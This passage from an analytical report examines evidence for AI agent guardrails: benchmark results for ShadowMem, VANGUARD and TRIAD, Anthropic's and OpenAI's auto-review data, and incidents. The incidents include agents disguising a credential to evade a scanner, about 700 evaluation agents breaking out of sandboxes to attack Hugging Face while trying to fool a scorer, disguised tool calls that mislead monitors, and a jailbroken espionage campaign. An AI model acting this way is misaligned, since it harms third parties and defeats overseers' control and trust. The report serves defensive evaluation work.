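Xiong and colleagues tested VANGUARD on four benchmarks, with an agent built on Qwen3-32B. Across the benchmarks, attacks succeeded 16.6% to 84.2% of the time without a guardrail and 5.4% to 8.8% of the time with VANGUARD. The AgentLAB part had 200 tool-chaining cases and 200 memory-poisoning cases, so it included a family that ShadowMem's tests left out. The 8.8% success rate on AgentLAB has a 95% interval of about 6% to 12%, much narrower than ShadowMem's. But they report only the combined rate for the two families, which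 could mean 17.5% for one and zero for the other.

The ShadowMem paper reports benign utility on only one benchmark, AgentDojo, where it was 68.0% both with and without VANGUARD. The largest drop in attack success, from 84.2% to 7.5%, was on LPS-Bench, a test of planning by computer-use agents. The paper gives no utility figure for LPS-Bench, so it isn't clear how many harmless plans VANGUARD would have blocked there.

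Predicting harm early is also difficult. On average across three of the benchmarks, attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time with no guardrail, 28.0% when VANGUARD was given only the first quarter of each run, and 7.2% when it was given the full record. More than half of its benefit therefore depended on later evidence. In training, the team also cut the record to 6,000 characters, roughly a thousand words, which is short for a long run.

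TRIAD, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues' *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), deals with the problem of runs that end as soon as the guardrail finds an attack. Its guard model, Tri-Guard, can let an action proceed, refuse the task, or tell the agent what is wrong and ask for a revised plan. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

The evaluation of TRIAD on Agent Security Bench paired 51 user tasks with 40 attacker goals, making 2,040 cases. Each attack planted text in either a tool's output or the user's own request. Averaged over both placements and four agents, TRIAD reduced the attack success rate from 74.5% to 10.4%. Agents completed the user's original task in 68.6% of the attacked cases, compared with 28.5% without TRIAD. Task completion matters because an agent can resist most attacks and still fail at nearly all of its users' tasks. When TRIAD used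 an existing guard model, TS-Guard, on an agent built on Qwen3-32B, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs fell to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 0.6% of the users' tasks.

TRIAD has some weaknesses that its average doesn't show. Attacks that used one template in the user's request still succeeded 23.8% of the time against the agent built on GPT-5.1. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful requests and harmless counterparts, agents refused at most 4.0% of harmless tasks without TRIAD and between 12.5% and 19.3% with it. The injection tests allowed at most five steps, and most of the tasks needed only two tool calls, so these tests are weak evidence about long-horizon threats.

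Sun and colleagues checked their training data for text from the test benchmarks and found no shared sequence of ten or more words. That makes direct copying unlikely, but Tri-Guard was still trained on prompt injection before being tested on it. The researchers leave unseen attacks for future work.

The table compares the three evaluations.

| | ShadowMem (Wang and colleagues) | JANUS (Xiong and colleagues) | TRIAD (Sun and colleagues) |
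|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and harms tested | Tool chaining, prompt injection | Tool chaining, prompt injection, memory poisoning, unsafe plans and tool use | Prompt injection, directly harmful requests |
| Cases behind the main results | 24 for tool chaining, 56 per injection result | 400 to 2,000 per benchmark | 2,040 per injection template |
| Attack success rate with the guardrail | 8.3% for tool chaining, 0.0% for persistent injection | 5.4% to 8.8% | 10.4% on average for injection |
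| Utility with the guardrail (without it) | 94.4% (100.0%) and 73.0% (74.8%) | 68.0% (68.0%), one benchmark only | 68.6% (28.5%), measured under attack |
| Length of runs | Up to 24 turns | Up to 20 turns in AgentLAB's default settings | Up to 5 steps for injection, 20 for harmful requests |
| Models behind the agents | Four | One | Four |
| Held-out attack family | No, but one held-out form of injection | No | No |
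| Attackers who adapt to the guardrail | Yes | No | No |

The three frameworks can't be ranked by attack success rate, because the attacks and agents differ. For example, ShadowMem's 25.0% against the best-informed attacker comes from a kind of test that the other two frameworks have not undergone.

### The claim that ShadowMem's evidence supports

Since ShadowMem's two experiments used different guardrails, its evidence supports two separate claims. The one for tool chaining could read:

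*A version of ShadowMem trained on tool chaining stopped 22 of 24 new attacks by a hostile user on an agent built on GPT-5.1. It stopped 18 of 24 when a strong automated attacker could read its internal messages. The agent completed 17 of 18 legitimate tasks. Attacks in the dataset averaged 3.4 turns.*

The one for prompt injection could read:

*A version of ShadowMem trained on prompt injection stopped all 56 persistent injections against each of three older models, in simulated banking and Slack tasks with up to six attack turns. The agents completed 81 of 111 legitimate tasks, compared with 83 without a guardrail.*

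These statements describe test results, so a developer would have to allow for chance before turning them into coverage claims. At the 95% level, the highest attack success rate consistent with the tool-chaining test is about 27% for the ordinary attacker and 47% for the best-informed one. For persistent injection, that maximum is at least 6%, and higher if cases with the same goal tend to have the same result. Neither claim extends to a single guardrail that handles both hostile users and hostile environments.

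A second team could narrow some of these limits without much work, because Wang and colleagues have released their code, data and trained models. It could start by running all 41 of the tool-chaining cases set aside for testing. If 3 of the 41 attacks succeeded, the upper limit for the ordinary attacker would fall from 27% to about 20%.

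## Evidence from deployed agents and incidents

Running the rest of ShadowMem's test cases would reduce the role of chance, but the cases would still be simulated tasks that last a few turns. Deployed agents work on real files, with settings their owners chose, and some run for days. Records of what they do can therefore reveal problems that no tester thought to include.

Records from deployed agents also have gaps. Nobody knows how many people have tried to misuse a deployed agent, whereas the number of attacks in a benchmark is known. The records also depend on someone noticing a problem. An attack that gets past a guardrail and does no visible damage leaves a log that looks like ordinary work.

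### Failures that OpenAI's evaluations missed

OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and found unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not covered. In one case, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The agent then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and told the user why. Each step could look acceptable by itself, although nobody would have approved the result.

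OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can stop a session until the user reviews it. The company also turned the failures into new evaluations. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

To test the monitor offline, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but gives no counts. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop on a machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out. The replays were inexact, since the model may act differently each time.

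In live use, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it might not have observed circumventions that the monitor missed. The statement also covers only that deployment. OpenAI published it on July 20, 2026, the same day it found evidence that agents in a different part of the company had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

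### Claude Code's auto mode in replays and live sessions

Anthropic's figures for auto mode are more detailed, but few of them come from live use. The 17% miss rate comes from an offline test of 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic drew the actions from employees' sessions and included one only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes any that nobody noticed.

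In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code submission has not necessarily approved overwriting the project's history. The classifier did better on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, missing 5.7%, perhaps because those cases depended less on what the user meant.

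Anthropic published further results in August 2026. The table puts them beside the earlier ones.

| Evidence | Setting | Result with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 52 dangerous actions from employees' sessions | Offline | 17% missed |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Offline | 5.7% missed |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding runs | Offline | 12% missed before changes, 7% after |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Controlled study | 11% missed, against 86.4% for the testers |
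| 720 prompt-injection attempts on each of three models | Simulated tasks | None succeeded |
| Sessions flagged for review, May to June 2026 | Live use | 2.4% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 6.3% with manual approval |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote the synthetic attacks and withheld some of them from Anthropic. The revised classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the previous version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the previous version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen, although the same company wrote all the attacks.

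In the controlled study, researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after seeing at least 50 other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. A framework that leaves difficult decisions to a person may therefore get weaker as a run gets longer. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful if they had been.

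The prompt-injection result shows very little about auto mode's benefit. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The same test gives clearer evidence about the auto-review mode in OpenAI's Codex, which uses a guard model to check riskier tool calls. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

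A separate stress test found far more misses than Anthropic had. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. The published counts imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets some actions through without a classifier check, including edits to files inside the project. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it did check, or 70%.

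Researchers constructed these scenarios, and a language model labelled most of the outcomes, with some human verification, so 81% isn't a real-world miss rate either. But the breakdown shows that which actions a guardrail checks can matter nearly as much as how well it checks them.

The comparison of flagged sessions is the closest Anthropic comes to a live result. It favours auto mode, but both percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged. If the system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both modes, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged either. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

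At Gusto, a company whose engineers use auto mode, about 10% of sessions have included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. At the false alarm rate that Anthropic measured, 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 checked actions.

Live records are more informative about how people configure their agents. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules. A test of manual approval with the default settings would use a configuration that many users have already changed.

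### What NVIDIA's red team kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of assessments by the company's red team, mostly of agents that people use through a chat service. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found some of the same four problems:

- People without a good reason to use the agent could still give it instructions.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
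- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

A benchmark that compares guard models in one fixed environment would not reveal any of these, because none is an error of judgement by a guard model. For example, several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the internal network. This mistake can't occur in a benchmark that assigns each agent one user, as benchmarks normally do.

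The team found that instructions to behave safely and reviews by a second model were unreliable against a skilled attacker. It recommends enforcing restrictions outside the model, as CaMeL and FIDES do. Blocking outgoing connections slowed the red team down but didn't stop it from getting some secrets out through the agent's chat replies.

NVIDIA does not say how many agents it assessed or how many proved exploitable, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The company also has a commercial interest in the advice, because it sells products for building and running AI agents, and one of the sandboxes it recommends, OpenShell, is its own.

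### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

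Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In either case, the agents went beyond their task to get a passing score.

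This combination was missing from the benchmarks discussed earlier. OWASP's list has entries for rogue agents and for communication between agents, but a developer could test each of them without testing whether isolated agents would start to cooperate. Some agents also took assignments from others. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. A guardrail trained on prompt injection is meant to detect an outsider's instructions, but these instructions came from agents running in the same evaluation.

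The horizon was also unusual because some agents had large enough budgets to run for many days, and their discoveries remained usable after their runs ended. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. The H in a coverage claim limits the length of one trajectory, so it would not capture harm that carries over from one agent's run to another's.

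Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access. It repaired the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

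Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible. The two companies made the connection on July 20, partly because credentials OpenAI found among its agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

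OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack. In preliminary replays, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Using Codex's instructions and agent software could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

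These results are offline, concern an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, and include no false alarm rates. The claim about cyber classifiers is especially weak. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on the evaluation as unsafe, but the agents were assigned to write exploits, so the classifiers would probably have flagged honest attempts too. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but it did not test whether they would have prevented the attack.

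The number of agents also makes "most of the dangerous actions" less reassuring. With about 700 agents attacking, even a check that rarely failed would probably have let one through, and one agent's success could help all the others. But staff could have stopped the whole group by acting on a single alert.

METR's investigation also suggests that trajectories can mislead the guardrails that read them. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised at least one tool call, so that the command they appeared to run was not the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right if the logs were intact but misleading, in which case a judge that relied on them would assess the wrong action.

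METR's own evidence has limits. METR focused on July 7 to 13, and its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity in that period. Because there was far too much text for people to read, METR delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It found errors in their work and expects that it missed others.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

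In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

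The users were the adversaries, as in AgentLAB's tool-chaining attacks. They claimed to be doing defensive security work and gave separate agents technical tasks that each looked legitimate. But AgentLAB puts all the requests in one trajectory of at most 20 turns by default, so a judge with the full history has a chance to connect them. In the campaign, the attackers' software kept track of the plan and combined results from many sessions over several days. A guardrail could therefore have checked one agent's entire trajectory without detecting the larger operation.

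Anthropic banned several accounts as it identified them. None of the four threat lists compared earlier has a separate entry for harm spread across accounts, and the benchmarks didn't test it.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. This is evidence that monitoring use over time can catch what a check of single tasks misses, but the attackers were also conspicuous, making several requests per second at the operation's peak. A slower group might have stayed hidden for longer.

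An attack success rate for Anthropic's guardrails would compare the harmful tasks that the agents carried out with all those the attackers requested, but Anthropic gives neither number. The number of intrusions, a handful among 30 targets, can't replace that rate because it depends mostly on how well the targets protected their networks and on the agents' mistakes. For example, Claude sometimes claimed to have found working credentials when it hadn't.

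### How the incidents differ from tests

The table compares both incidents with AgentLAB, whose attacks are longer than those in most of the benchmarks discussed earlier.

| | AgentLAB | Hugging Face breach | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 to 20 turns by default | About five days, after related activity since May | Several days, over many sessions |
| Number of agents | One target agent | About 1,200 communicating, about 700 attacking | Groups of agents, total not disclosed |
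| Source of the harm | Hostile user or planted content | Agents exceeding their task | Hostile users |
| State of the safeguards | None, or one simple defence at a time | Sandbox and security alerts on, product guardrails off | Safety training and misuse detection on |

Neither incident is simply a case of a guardrail failing to stop an attack it was monitoring. The next table shows which safeguards were running and which were not.

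| Incident | Safeguard | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Network limits on the sandbox | On | Agents got around them |
| Hugging Face | Security alerts | On | Detected activity in June, but staff let the run continue |
| Hugging Face | Cyber classifiers | Switched off | Untested |
| Hugging Face | Product instructions and auto-review | Absent | Untested |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Not running | Untested |
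| Espionage | Claude's safety training | On | Operators persuaded agents to do the tasks |
| Espionage | Anthropic's misuse detection | On | Detected the campaign, but some intrusions succeeded |

The Hugging Face breach is therefore strong evidence against the sandbox and the response to alerts, but it is no evidence that OpenAI's product guardrails would have failed. It shows that a guardrail's coverage depends on where a developer runs it. A coverage claim about "our agents" would be false if it left out agents in training and evaluation, where OpenAI often ran its models without these safeguards. The espionage campaign is better evidence of a guardrail failure, because the safety training was active and the agents still did the work.

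### From counting incidents to estimating a rate

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions 44 documented incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. That number alone doesn't show how often guardrails fail. For attacks on guarded agents, the number of known incidents, I, is the product of four quantities:

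I = N × a × s × d

N is the number of runs, a is the share of runs that contain an attack, s is the attack success rate (the share of those attacks that succeed despite the guardrail), and d is the share of successful attacks that somebody notices and reports.

Suppose 1,000 of a company's runs contain an attack, 5% of the attacks succeed, and people notice 20% of the successes. The company will know of 10 incidents. It would also know of 10 if only 100 runs contained an attack and 50% of the attacks succeeded. If better monitoring let people notice 80% of the successes, the count would rise from 10 to 40, although the guardrail would be no worse.

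To estimate s, a developer would first have to log every run, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. Each log should record the model, the guardrail version, the user's permission settings, every proposed action, the guardrail's decision and what actually ran. Without the settings, nobody could distinguish guardrail failures from runs in which the guardrail was off. The agent should not be able to alter the log.

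Reviewers would then have to check random samples of both the actions the guardrail approved and those it blocked. For example, suppose it blocks 5,000 of a million actions. Reviewers check 500 of the blocked actions and find 100 dangerous ones, which suggests about 1,000 among all 5,000. They also check 10,000 approved actions and find two dangerous ones, which suggests about 200 among all 995,000. The estimated miss rate is 200 out of 1,200, or about 17%.

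With only two dangerous actions in the larger sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 42%. Reviewers could narrow this range by sampling more heavily from actions that look risky, such as deletions and messages to outsiders, then weighting the results to match ordinary use. For harm spread over many steps, they would have to sample whole runs, or all the runs linked to a user or project, because a reviewer who saw only one action would miss the same harm as a guardrail that checked only one.

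Reviewers will miss some harm too. Developers can measure this by inserting harmless test attacks into live work and counting how many the reviewers find, much as Anthropic did in its study when it replaced the text of a permission prompt without running the command. They can also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a developer's monitor finds 40 incidents and outsiders report 25, with 10 on both lists. The monitor found 40% of the incidents that outsiders reported, so if it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 100. If serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is probably higher.

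Comparing sources requires companies to share enough detail to identify reports of the same incident, as OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually did. METR recommends that investigations report which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether the agents cooperated or tried to deceive people. To support an incident rate, developers would also have to publish how many runs under the same conditions had no known incident, and how many of those runs someone had checked.
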